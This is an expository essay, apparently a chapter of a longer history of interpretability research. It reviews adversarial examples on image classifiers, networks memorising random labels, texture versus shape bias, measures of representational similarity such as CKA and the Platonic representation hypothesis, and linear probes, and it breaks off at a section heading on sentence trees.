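Szegedy and colleagues picked a wrong label l for an image x and searched for a very small change r to the pixels that would make the network answer l. They did this by minimising

c·|r| + loss(x + r, l)

where the loss is the network's error if l counts as the right answer, and c sets how much the size of the change matters. On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, the pixels in 64 AlexNet examples changed by about 0.0065 on average. In the examples they printed, AlexNet called every altered photograph an ostrich.

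Random changes do much less harm than adversarial ones. For one network trained on handwritten digits, adversarial changes of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise of about 1 per pixel made the digits hardly readable, yet accuracy was still 51%. The adversarial images also fooled other networks, so they can't just exploit accidents in one network's weights. Images altered to fool a network with two hidden layers of 200 units made a network with two hidden layers of 100 units get 20.3% of the digits wrong, while slightly larger random noise caused no errors.

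Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found a faster method, which moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in whichever direction raises the error J:

x′ = x + ε·sign(∂J/∂x)

This made a network label a picture of a panda as a gibbon with ε = 0.007, roughly the smallest change that an ordinary digital image can record.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" argues that such tiny changes work because there are so many pixels. Suppose a unit adds up 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. If every pixel changes by 0.007 in the direction its weight favours, the total moves by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.007, or 0.7. If the changes have random signs, they mostly cancel, and the total typically moves by only about 0.007. This explanation requires only addition, whereas earlier ones relied on the nonlinearity of deep networks.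 If it is right, networks without hidden layers should have the same weakness, and they do. When each pixel was changed by 0.25, which left the digits readable, such a network got 99.9% of them wrong, compared with 89.4% for a deep network.

Goodfellow and colleagues took these results to suggest that image classifiers don't learn the true concepts behind the labels. They compared the classifiers to a "Potemkin village", a façade, because they work well on ordinary images but fail on unusual ones. The inference is natural, since someone who has the concept of a panda can apply it to anything that is still obviously a panda.

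But a wrong answer doesn't show that the network has no internal representation of pandas, because the answer depends on a sum of many contributions. A hidden state might respond reliably to pandas and still be outweighed by thousands of tiny contributions from elsewhere. The changed label does show that the answer depends on things that people ignore. Whatever the network has in place of a concept of pandas, it doesn't control the answer in the way that a person's concept would.

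Training on adversarial examples reduced a deep network's error on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, though the network was still very confident when it was wrong. Vulnerability to such examples persists, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) argues that it is normal for convolutional networks.

### Fitting random labels

An experiment on memory gave another reason for doubt. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) took CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, and replaced every training label with a random one. One truck might now be labeled "frog" and the next "horse", so there was nothing to learn except which label went with which picture. They then trained ordinary networks on these labels with the usual settings.

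One network with about 1.6 million weights fitted all the random labels. Its accuracy on new photographs was 9.78%, about the same as guessing. When trained on the true labels, the same network also reached 100% on the training photographs, but it classified 85.75% of new ones correctly. On ImageNet, a larger network learned 95.2% of the random labels. Training on random labels took only a little longer than training on true ones, and networks could even fit random labels to images of pure noise.

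Networks trained on real labels do more than memorise. If they only memorised, the first network would have scored about 10% on new photographs in both cases. The experiment shows that perfect performance on the training set is not evidence of anything beyond memory, and that nothing in the design of these networks forces them to find a general rule.

This was a problem for the usual explanation of why learning works, which *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) sets out. If a learning method can express only simple rules, and one of those rules fits the training data, that rule should do nearly as well on new data. But these networks fitted random labels, which a method limited to simple rules would have failed to do. Zhang and colleagues also found that the standard techniques for discouraging overly complicated solutions were neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance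 on new images. Something about real labels, or about how training searches for weights, must lead networks to solutions that generalise.

*What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) describes networks that first learned random labels and then trained on different photographs with true labels. The first task helped in some settings and hurt in others, because the later layers had become too specialised. A network can therefore pick up regularities in images while it memorises arbitrary labels for them, so the choice between "learned a concept" and "stored a table" is too crude.

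### Surface statistics

Good performance on new photographs rules out pure memorisation, but the new photographs usually come from the same collection as the old ones. They may share regularities that have little to do with the objects, such as typical backgrounds or the amount of fine detail. Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, suspected that this explained how networks could be so accurate and yet so easy to fool. (People later raised the same doubt about language models.)

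To test it, they needed to change the statistics of the images without making the objects hard to recognise. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from coarse ones that describe large patches of light and dark to fine ones that describe sharp detail. Jo and Bengio made one version of CIFAR-10 by removing the finest waves, and another by choosing about a tenth of the waves at random and removing those same waves from every image. Then they trained a 200-layer network on each version and tested it on all of them. These are the error rates:

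| Training images | Tested on originals | Tested without fine waves | Tested without random waves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 5.2% | 23.4% | 11.3% |
| Without fine waves | 6.4% | 7.1% | 17.1% |
| Without random waves | 6.5% | 34.2% | 5.9% |
| All three versions | 5.4% | 7.3% | 6.3% |

The worst gap was 28 percentage points, between 5.9% and 34.2%. A 92-layer network had almost exactly the same worst gap, so extra depth didn't produce the noticeably more abstract representation people had hoped for. On photographs of house numbers, the gaps were at most about 8 points.

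Jo and Bengio concluded that networks tend to learn surface statistics instead of abstract concepts. The table is better evidence that networks learn surface statistics than that they fail to learn abstract concepts. The network trained on the original images relied on fine detail to some extent, but some of what it learned did not depend on that detail, since it still got over 76% of the images right when the detail was missing, compared with 10% for guessing. Networks trained on either filtered version did nearly as well on the originals as the network trained on the originals.

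Training on all three versions almost closed the gap. Jo and Bengio thought the network had more likely acquired a superficial tolerance for these particular filters than learned concepts. They may be right, and another kind of filter might reopen the gap. But if a network's success on filtered images is no evidence that it has concepts, its failure on them can't be very strong evidence that it has none. Jo and Bengio also judged by eye that the filtered objects were recognisable, without measuring how much the filters affected people, and they conceded that people see a far greater variety of lighting and viewpoints than any network trained on CIFAR-10.

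### Patterns that people cannot see

All of this left open whether an adversarial change exploits random quirks of the network or adds something to the image that really does go with the wrong label. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued for the second in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (2019) defined a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two categories, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average, meaning it tends to indicate the right category. It is also robust if the average stays positive after someone makes the most damaging small change to every image. Floppy ears might be a robust feature of dogs, while a faint pattern across thousands of pixels might be useful but not robust. Ordinary training rewards a network for using either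 kind.

In their main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues picked a different category for each photograph in a training set, such as "cat" for a photograph of a dog. They changed the pixels slightly until an ordinary network classified the dog as a cat, and then labelled the picture "cat". To a person, almost every label in the resulting training set looked wrong. They then trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

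| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, same new label for every member of a category | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most surprising. If every dog in the training set is labelled "cat", a network that relies on visible features will label real dogs as cats. The new network still classified 43.7% of real photographs correctly, so it must have learned from the faint patterns, even though the visible features were paired with the wrong labels. Those patterns must also occur in unaltered photographs, or learning them would not have helped.

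This also explains why one adversarial example fools many networks. If the patterns are in the data, different networks will tend to learn them. Ilyas and colleagues trained five kinds of network on the altered pictures. The kinds that learned most from these pictures were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples.

Critics accepted the results more readily than the interpretation. Eric Wallace pointed out that the new labels came from a network trained on correct ones, so knowledge could have leaked from the first network to the second. Ilyas and colleagues agreed, but said that only the fragile patterns could have leaked, which is a good reply for the last row. For the middle row, Gabriel Goh found that robust features could account for a small part of the accuracy. Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial examples that don't use the fragile patterns and from which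 a network can't learn anything useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and treats them as blind spots of one set of weights. So the title of the 2019 paper is too strong, since adversarial examples include both features and bugs.

If the patterns are real regularities, a network that uses them has learned to predict labels, as it was trained to do, in a way that people hadn't noticed. Ilyas and colleagues therefore called adversarial examples a "human phenomenon". A change counts as too small to matter only by human standards, which the network was not trained to share. They also concluded that restrictions that make feature visualisations look natural may hide patterns that the network really uses.

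However, the test photographs in this experiment came from the same collections as the training photographs, so the results can't distinguish a pattern in the fur of dogs from a pattern in how the collection's dog pictures were cropped or compressed. Jo and Bengio raised the same worry. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that some fragile features are entangled with robust ones, and so are less alien than they look, while others respond to accidents of the dataset.

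Buckner argued in 2020 that the patterns might be artefacts, a possibility missing from the debate over whether they were real or just noise. Artefacts are systematic patterns that arise from the interaction between an instrument and the world. For example, a train's horn seems to drop in pitch as the train passes, although the horn doesn't change. This effect misleads people about the horn unless they know its cause, in which case they can use it to measure the train's speed.

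His closest analogy is from mathematics, where approximating a sudden step with a sum of smooth waves produces an overshoot just beside the step. Adding more waves makes the overshoot narrower but never removes it. The overshoot reliably shows where the step is but is misleading about its height. A deep network, which transforms its input many times, might produce similar predictive by-products.

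Buckner did not claim to know that the patterns are artefacts. Some birds, he noted, see differences between colours that most people can't, and those differences are real. He wanted a theory of which kinds of network produce which fragile features, and he suggested comparing networks with different designs, since a feature that turns up in all of them is less likely to come from any one design. The fact that adversarial examples transfer between networks is some evidence of this kind. But it isn't much, because the networks were all fairly similar and might share their artefacts. (Whether a network could have concepts that people lack is a further question, which philosophers have since taken up.)

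Adversarial changes may also affect people to some degree. Buckner describes an experiment in which Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues altered images in ways that misled people who saw them only briefly. In another, Zhenglong Zhou and Chaz Firestone showed people adversarial images and asked them to guess, from a list, which label a computer had given. They did much better than chance. Neither result shows that people and networks see alike, because the first depends on brief viewing and in the second people were guessing a computer's answer instead of giving their own. People can see that a cloud looks like a dog without thinking that it is one, but a network trained only to give labels has never had to learn this distinction. Still, people seem to faintly see at least some of the patterns that networks respond to, which makes it harder to maintain that those patterns are wholly alien.

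### Texture against shape

Other shortcuts are easier to describe than the patterns in adversarial examples. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether networks recognise objects by shape, as most researchers then assumed, or by surface texture such as fur. They made 1,280 images in which shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat with an elephant's skin, using a program that redraws one photograph with the texture of another. People and networks assigned each image to one of 16 categories. The people saw each image for 0.3 seconds and were not told anything about shape or texture beforehand.

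The score counts only answers that match one of the two:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People scored 95.9%. A widely used 50-layer network called ResNet-50 scored 22.1%, and AlexNet scored 42.9%. The networks mostly called the cat an elephant.

Geirhos and colleagues then tested whether the cause was the networks or their training. They repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81%. It was also more accurate under most kinds of distortion, such as noise, even though it had not been trained on them. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right answer among its top five guesses for 70% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, but for only 10% of the repainted ones. Small patches were nearly enough to classify the ordinary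 photographs, so training on them did little to make networks learn overall shape. The texture bias therefore came from the ImageNet training images, and the same network design could learn to rely on shape more as people do.

More recent work has criticised the test itself. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that people often couldn't agree on what texture an image was supposed to have. The score also doesn't show how much a network recognises overall, so one that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right scores the same as one that gets 80% and 20%. When networks could output any of their usual labels instead of just 16, they identified the shape in only 4% of the images and the texture in 21%. According to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), removing the background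 texture raises an ordinary network's shape bias about as much as training on repainted pictures does, even though the network itself is unchanged.

Kim and colleagues built a replacement test that shows shape and texture in separate images and measures how high the right label ranks among all the network's guesses. ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49 on this test, which is no preference, compared with 0.77 on the old one. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, removed shape, texture and colour from images in turn and found that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear. Newer designs relied less on local shape. Colour mattered most in medical images, and texture mattered most in satellite images.

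These findings conflict less than the titles suggest. Kim and colleagues measured which cues a network can use when it gets one at a time, while Geirhos and colleagues measured which cue it follows when shape and texture conflict. A network could recognise shapes and still follow texture in the second test. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that ordinary networks still mostly follow texture on a new set of conflicting images, and that guiding their training with language moves them towards shape. The claim that convolutional networks see only texture has not survived, but there is still good support for the idea that training determines how much they rely on shape. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports another kind of training that increases this reliance.

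Larger models trained on more varied data look more like people in this respect. On their new test, Kim and colleagues found a clear preference for shape in every version they tried of OpenCLIP, which is trained on pictures with captions, and DINOv2, which is trained on pictures alone. The old test showed no clear preference in two of the three OpenCLIP versions. The old test also implied that training against adversarial examples makes networks rely more on shape. On the new test, such training made no significant difference to their preference, so resisting small changes to pixels and recognising objects by shape seem to be separate abilities.

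Models that answer questions about pictures in words don't have a fixed preference for shape or texture. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) reports that the wording of the question could push such models towards either one with little effect on their accuracy, while neutral wording usually gave results close to those from wording that favoured shape. Both kinds of information must have been available inside the model, since the picture and the weights stayed the same when the question changed.

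## Whether different networks learn the same representation, 2000 to 2026

Two people can both believe that dogs bark even though their brains have different numbers of neurons, wired differently. In the 1980s the philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that a thought gets its meaning from its position in activation space, so people mean similar things by "dog" if they have similar activation patterns for it. Fodor and Lepore objected in *Holism* (1992) that such similarity makes no sense across different networks. We can measure the distance between two activation vectors only if they have the same number of entries, and Elman's hidden layer had 70 units while Bullinaria's had 300. Even if two layers both have 70 units, nothing makes the fifth unit in one correspond to the fifth in the other. So if meaning lies in similarity between patterns, two networks could hardly ever share a meaning.

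Fodor and Lepore also thought that even a good measure of similarity would not provide a theory of meaning, because it would not explain what a thought refers to or what would make the thought true.

### Comparing distances instead of patterns

Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell answered the objection about different units in 2000. They measured the distances between patterns within each network, then compared the two sets of distances. Here is a made-up example with three stimuli:

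| | Network A (two units) | Network B (three units) |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern for a cat | (1, 1) | (2, 0, 4) |
| Pattern for a dog | (1, 4) | (3, 2, 6) |
| Pattern for a car | (5, 1) | (0, 4, 0) |
| Distance from cat to dog | 3 | 3 |
| Distance from cat to car | 4 | 6 |
| Distance from dog to car | 5 | 7 |

The vectors (1, 4) and (3, 2, 6) can't be subtracted because they have different lengths, but each network has three distances between the cat, the dog and the car, and the two sets of distances have a correlation of 0.96. In both networks, the cat and dog are closest together and the dog and car are furthest apart. Three distances are weak evidence, since two unrelated networks would have them in the same order one time in six. A hundred stimuli give 4,950 distances, which makes a chance match much less likely.

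Laakso and Cottrell trained networks to name colours, varying both the number of hidden units and the way the input units coded the colour. The distances between hidden states were strongly correlated across networks. Churchland had already used an early version of these results in 1998 to reply to Fodor and Lepore. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy agrees that the results answer the objection about different units, but not the one about reference and truth. Some of the correlation might come from the inputs, because even random weights tend to give similar inputs similar hidden states. Varying the input code partly guards against this. But all the networks learned to name the same colours, so the experiment couldn't show whether networks trained on different tasks would also have similar distances.

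In 2008 the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced the same idea to brain research under the name representational similarity analysis. It can compare any two systems that respond to the same stimuli, including a brain and a neural network.

### Centred kernel alignment

Simon Kornblith and colleagues popularised another score, centred kernel alignment or CKA, in 2019. Let X be a table of one network's activations, with a row for each stimulus and a column for each unit, after subtracting each unit's average. Let Y be the same for the other network. The simplest version is

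CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

Each entry of XᵀY measures how much one unit in X and one unit in Y rise and fall together across the stimuli. The bars denote the square root of the sum of the squared entries. According to *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), the score is also the cosine of the angle between the two networks' tables of similarities between stimuli, so it runs from 0 to 1. For networks A and B it is 0.98. Under certain conditions, the score is equivalent to a form of representational similarity analysis, according to *System identification of neural systems* (2023).

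*Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) notes that rotating a layer's axes or multiplying all its activations by the same number leaves CKA unchanged, but stretching the layer in a single direction does not. Both properties can make CKA misleading. Rotating the axes of a scene network removed most of the lamp and bed detectors that Bau and colleagues had found, yet the rotated layer would have a CKA of 1 with the original. Stretching lowers CKA, even though the information remains just as usable because the next layer could undo the stretch by adjusting its weights.

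Two networks can compute the same function and still have a CKA score below 1. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) prove this for networks that rebuild their input using only weighted sums. In their idealised version of training, two runs from different random weights almost surely end with a CKA below 1, however much data they receive. Shrinking the weights slightly during training, as Hinton did with his family trees, removes the difference between runs on the same data.

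CKA also gives most weight to the directions in which activations vary most. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports that three directions carried 80% of the weight in one comparison of vision and language models. Two networks may therefore score highly because they agree on a few broad distinctions, even if they agree little on finer ones.

Finally, even unrelated networks score above zero. Suppose someone mixes up the labels in network B, so that its pattern for a car might count as its pattern for a cat. Its CKA with network A, averaged over all six ways of assigning the three labels, is still 0.70, which makes a score of 0.98 much less impressive. This chance level falls as the number of stimuli grows, but it rises as the activations spread over more directions.

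### Comparisons with the brain

In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues compared networks with recordings from monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system that helps them recognise objects. For each recording site, they fitted a weighted sum of a network's units to the site's responses to some images, then used that sum to predict the site's responses to other images. The better a network was at recognising objects, the better it predicted the recordings, although nobody had trained the networks on brain data. The top layer of the best network accounted for about half of the variation in the recordings that was not noise. An intermediate layer best matched an earlier visual area.

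Seyed-Mahdi Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte used representational similarity analysis the same year to compare 37 models with the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys and people. This region strongly separates animate from inanimate things, which most of the models did not do. AlexNet came closest to matching the region, but it fully explained the human data only after the researchers added readouts trained on distinctions such as animate versus inanimate and adjusted the weight given to each layer.

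These results made it harder to regard the features of deep networks as accidents of engineering, because training for object recognition had produced states resembling those of a brain that recognises objects. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, suggest that brains and networks resemble each other because both must extract structure from images and sounds. They also cite a proposal by Richard Antonello and Alexander Huth that the generality of a network's representations matters more than its task.

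A match of this kind is limited evidence, though. Fitting weighted sums shows that a network contains the information in a brain area in a usable form, but not that the network uses the information or that the brain computes it in the same way. A strong division between animate and inanimate things can account for much of a match in distances, even if the two systems arrange animals quite differently. AlexNet, the best match in the human comparison, also misclassified slightly altered photographs as ostriches. A network can therefore resemble the brain on ordinary photographs and differ greatly from it on altered ones.

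### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh and colleagues proposed that networks with different designs, tasks and kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They named the hypothesis after Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. They compared pictures and sentences to the shadows, and claimed that a large enough model of either would come to represent the world that produced them.

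Some of the evidence comes from joining networks. In 2015 Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi connected the early layers of one vision network to the late layers of another through a single trained linear layer, and the combined network still worked well. Jack Merullo and colleagues later connected a vision network to a language model in this way, and the language model could describe pictures. The later layers must have been able to use activations from a different network, although the trained linear layer may account for part of the result.

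Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models using nearest neighbours. For each picture, they found the pictures with the closest activation vectors in each model, then counted how many of these neighbours each pair of models had in common. Models that did well on a wide range of visual tasks shared more neighbours with each other than weak models did.

To compare vision with language, Huh and colleagues took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each pair, they found the ten nearest pictures in a vision model and the ten nearest captions in a language model. Language models that were better at predicting text shared more neighbours with vision models, even though most of the models were trained on only pictures or only text. But the highest score was about 0.16 out of 1, or fewer than two shared neighbours in ten, compared with about 0.01 by chance. The researchers left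 open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a major difference.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" (2024) suggests three reasons for convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, so training on more tasks leaves fewer options. Larger networks are more likely to be able to compute the best solution. And training seems to favour simple solutions, which would make large networks less likely to find complicated and idiosyncratic ones.

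Huh and colleagues also give a mathematical argument about idealised learners that have to distinguish things that occur close together in time from things paired at random. Up to a constant, the similarity that such a learner assigns to a and b approaches

log[P(a, b) / (P(a)·P(b))]

where P(a, b) is the probability that they occur together. If dogs appear 10% of the time, leads 5%, and both together 3%, the ratio is 0.03/0.005, or 6, and the similarity is log 6. Now suppose that every event in the world produces exactly one picture and one sentence, and that no two events share either. The pictures then occur together exactly as often as the sentences do, and as often as the events themselves. A learner that sees only pictures and a learner that sees only sentences will end up with the same similarities.

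This would change the old argument about statistics, in which Thornton worried that Elman's clusters showed only how words occur together in the training text. On this account, words occur together partly because the things they describe do, so learning the statistics of text is one way of learning the statistics of the world. For example, Huh and colleagues arranged colours by how often they occur together in photographs, and separately by what language models had learned from text. Both arrangements roughly matched how people perceive colours.

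Real pictures and sentences don't correspond one to one. Huh and colleagues mention that no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", and that words may not convey what it is like to watch a total eclipse. They expect the information that the two kinds of data share to limit agreement. Longer, more detailed captions improved the agreement, which supports this.

### How much convergence is there?

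Larger models usually have wider layers, which raise the CKA score expected by chance. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) suspected that this explained part of the trend toward greater similarity in larger models. Some layers in their comparison had eight times as many units as there were picture-caption pairs. Larger models also have more layers, and researchers usually report the highest score between any layer of one network and any layer of the other. Two 12-layer networks give 144 scores, while two 40-layer networks give 1,600, so the deeper pair's highest score is more likely to be high by chance.

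Gröger and colleagues corrected for both problems by shuffling the captions many times, and taking the best match between layers each time. If s is the real score, 1 is the maximum and τ is a cut-off that about 95% of the shuffled scores don't exceed, the corrected score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if that is negative. A raw score of 0.6 with a cut-off of 0.5 becomes 0.2.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and they found no systematic increase with model size. The correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that the representations in different models increasingly match in which things are close to each other, but not in the distances between them. They called this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, because Aristotle wrote about relations between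 things.

Shi and colleagues give a reason why two networks could agree on which stimuli are neighbours without agreeing on the distances between them. In an idealised setting, they prove that two different training goals can lead to the same relations on different scales. If the squared distance between two stimuli is D in one learner, it approaches 2(1 − e^(−D/2t)) in the other, where t is a positive constant. With t = ½, squared distances of 1, 2 and 3 become about 1.26, 1.73 and 1.90. Their order stays the same, so every stimulus keeps its neighbours, but CKA falls below 1.

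Shi and colleagues also question whether the correction removed a real trend. The layers with the highest chance level need not be the layers that match best, so a correction based on the best match anywhere may subtract too much from large models. In one family of language models, the correction changed the correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. When they fixed the layers in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, the correction did not reverse the trend. They therefore regard convergence of the overall arrangement as an open question.

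A different problem with the evidence about neighbours is that it depends on the size of the set. In a set of 1,024 pictures, the closest match to a photograph of a car might be any other vehicle, because nothing more similar is available. In a much larger set, a vision model's closest match might be a car in the same pose, while a language model's might be a caption about the same make of car. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the set to 15 million pictures and captions, the share of the ten nearest neighbours that the two kinds of model had in common fell from 0.135 to 0.008.

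Shi and colleagues point out that an item's ten nearest neighbours among millions lie much closer to it than its ten nearest among a thousand, so the larger test measures finer distinctions. That explains some of the fall, but two vision models or two language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on similarly large sets, so models trained on the same kind of data largely agree on these fine distinctions. When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of the set as neighbours, agreement between vision and language models stayed stable as the set grew.

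To test whether the captions left out too much, Koepke and colleagues used an AI model to help write captions of up to 500 words. Longer captions increased agreement between vision and language models at first, but the improvement stopped at 100 to 250 words, and agreement remained well below that between two vision models. Newer language models didn't close the gap either. Among the 55 they tested, the models that scored highest on reasoning tests no longer followed the earlier trend, although the trend partly continued when performance was measured on the tests Huh and colleagues had used.

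Vision and language models seem to organize broad categories of things in similar ways. This is a substantial result for models that learned from different kinds of data, and it fits what Huh and colleagues found with 1,024 pictures. It gives much less support to the idea that the models will eventually have the same representation.

### The same picture from different insides

Even networks that behave identically can have different representations. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour, so running it on every position produces the whole picture. Plotting each hidden unit's activation at every position produces a picture of that unit too.

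One of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where each picture was generated by a network. A visitor saw 15 pictures and chose the ones she liked, and the program made new versions by changing the networks that generated them. This process produced a network that draws a skull, though nobody had set out to make one. Kumar and colleagues then took a network with the same layers, gave it random weights and trained it in the ordinary way to reproduce the skull, which it did almost perfectly.

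In the bred network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers, and separate units corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. Changing a single weight could open the mouth or make the skull wink. The trained network's hidden units showed an irregular patchwork that became symmetric only at the output, and changing any of its weights distorted the skull in meaningless ways. Kumar and colleagues call this a fractured entangled representation, fractured because the network computes one thing, such as the shape of an eye socket, separately in several places, and entangled because things that should be independent affect each other.

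Single units may be the wrong thing to study, as Szegedy and colleagues had argued, so Kumar and colleagues also examined principal components and changed the weights in random directions. The trained network still looked disorganised.

The comparison clearly shows that a network's output doesn't determine its internal representation, but its relevance to large models is uncertain. The visitors had repeatedly chosen networks whose variations looked good, so it isn't surprising that changing the bred network's weights alters its picture in sensible ways. The trained network was rewarded only for reproducing one picture, not for being able to draw others. Huh and colleagues expect networks with many tasks to converge, but allow that specialised systems may not.

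Kumar and colleagues give GPT-3, released in 2020, as an example among language models. It correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three attempts, but answered ten for three chickens, two ducks and four geese every time. This might mean that it added animals and stationery in different ways, although a few wrong answers can have other causes. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that such signs are harder to find in newer models, but argue that a model could give only correct answers and still be fractured, as the skull is. Several networks could also converge on the same fractured representation, and a high similarity score would then not reveal the problem.

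### What agreement can show about content

Even if two networks treat the same inputs as similar, we can still ask what they represent. A state that responds to dogs, and to horses in poor light, might represent dogs or dogs-or-horses, just as the brain area that responds to faces and outlets might represent faces or both. Jerry Fodor raised this problem in 1987 for theories on which a state represents whatever causes it. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that comparing networks can't settle the question, because two networks that respond to the same dogs and horses will match whether their states represent dogs or dogs-or-horses. This is a realistic worry, since different networks often misclassify the same adversarial images.

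Landau and Keren consider the proposal that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, where evolution determines the function. Donald Davidson's story of Swampman challenges this proposal. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance creates an exact duplicate of a person, whose brain works like anyone's but has no evolutionary history. Language models have no such history either. Nicholas Shea answers that learning and feedback can also give states functions, so Swampman would acquire representations as he interacted with the world. Landau and Keren think a trained network might have representations for a similar reason. They want researchers to identify the states that carry content, find out how those states contribute to success and failure at particular tasks, and trace which later parts of the network use them.

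Landau and Keren also cite the correction by Gröger and colleagues as evidence that Fodor's problem has practical consequences. The correction seems to be weak evidence for this, because shuffling captions tests whether two networks' representations match more closely than chance would predict. Even a perfect match would leave it unclear whether both networks represented "dog" or "dog or horse".

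Their main criticism applies to a strong reading of the Platonic hypothesis, on which models recover the structure of reality. Huh and colleagues encourage this reading by comparing their hypothesis to the view that science is converging on the truth. But they also say that the "events" in their mathematics could be anything that indexes observations, with no further physical meaning. On this weaker reading, the hypothesis predicts only that models will learn similar statistics. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports that researchers still don't agree on what the models are supposed to be converging to.

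One might reply that structure is all there is to represent. Structural realists in the philosophy of science hold that successful theories capture how things in the world are related, even when they are wrong about what those things are. In *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, Culcu (2025) connects this view to neural networks and says that if they discover real patterns, different designs should converge. But structure alone is a weak constraint on what a network represents. Max Newman pointed out in 1928, in reply to Bertrand Russell, that any collection with enough members can be arranged to have a given structure. Network A's distances of 3, 4 and 5 fit three towns as well as they fit a cat, a dog and a car. Fodor and Lepore had made a similar point about reference.

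Networks could also agree without having discovered anything about the world. Culcu contrasts structural realism with the view that people impose structures on experience because they are useful. She classified five machine learning papers and found that three took this second view and none were realist, but the sample is too small to show what the field believes, and only one person classified it. Many models share much of their training data and have similar designs, and Huh and colleagues add that researchers prefer systems that resemble people and designs that suit the available computers. These similarities and preferences could push networks towards the same representation whether or not it matches the world. A match with a monkey's brain is harder to explain this way, because monkeys don't learn to see from internet photographs. But Huh and colleagues cite a finding by Colin Conwell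 and colleagues that a network's training data has a large effect on how well it matches a brain.

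## From reading information out to showing that the network uses it, 2016 to 2026

Similarity scores compare whole layers, so they don't show what a particular layer encodes or whether the network uses that information. To find out what a layer encodes, researchers trained small models, called probes, to read specific properties from activation vectors. A successful probe proved less than many people had assumed, because a probe can read a property that the network doesn't use. Researchers therefore also began to change the vectors and observe how the output changed.

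### Linear probes

Bullinaria's search for a direction that separates short vowels from long ones was already a kind of probe. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, turned the idea into a general procedure for deep networks. One freezes a trained network, runs labelled images through it and saves one layer's activation vector h for each image. Then one trains a separate linear classifier to predict the label from h alone:

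probabilities = softmax(W·h + b)

The expression W·h + b gives one weighted sum per category, and softmax turns these sums into probabilities. Researchers fit W and b on some of the images, measure the error on others, and repeat this for each of the remaining layers. The probe's errors aren't used to update the network, so probing doesn't change it. Training a linear classifier can't get stuck at poor values of W and b, so differences in error between layers are unlikely to come from bad luck in training the probes.

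Alain and Bengio placed probes at 16 successive points in ResNet-50. The probes' error in classifying images into 1,000 categories fell from 94% at the first point to 31% at the last, rising only once, by one percentage point. Training directly rewarded only the last layer for making the categories linearly separable, so the steady improvement in the earlier layers was a by-product.

Part of the improvement came from giving later probes more numbers to work with. Alain and Bengio kept the probes small by averaging each feature over the whole image, which left the first probe with 256 numbers and the last with 2,048. But the error also fell from 77% to 51% across six points in the network where the probe always had 1,024 numbers, so depth must have helped too.

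Probes were also tried on a smaller network for handwritten digits before any training. Their error fell from 8% to 2% as the digits passed through layers with random weights. Someone who saw only the 2% might have credited it to training, even though random weights can produce it.

### Finding a sentence's tree

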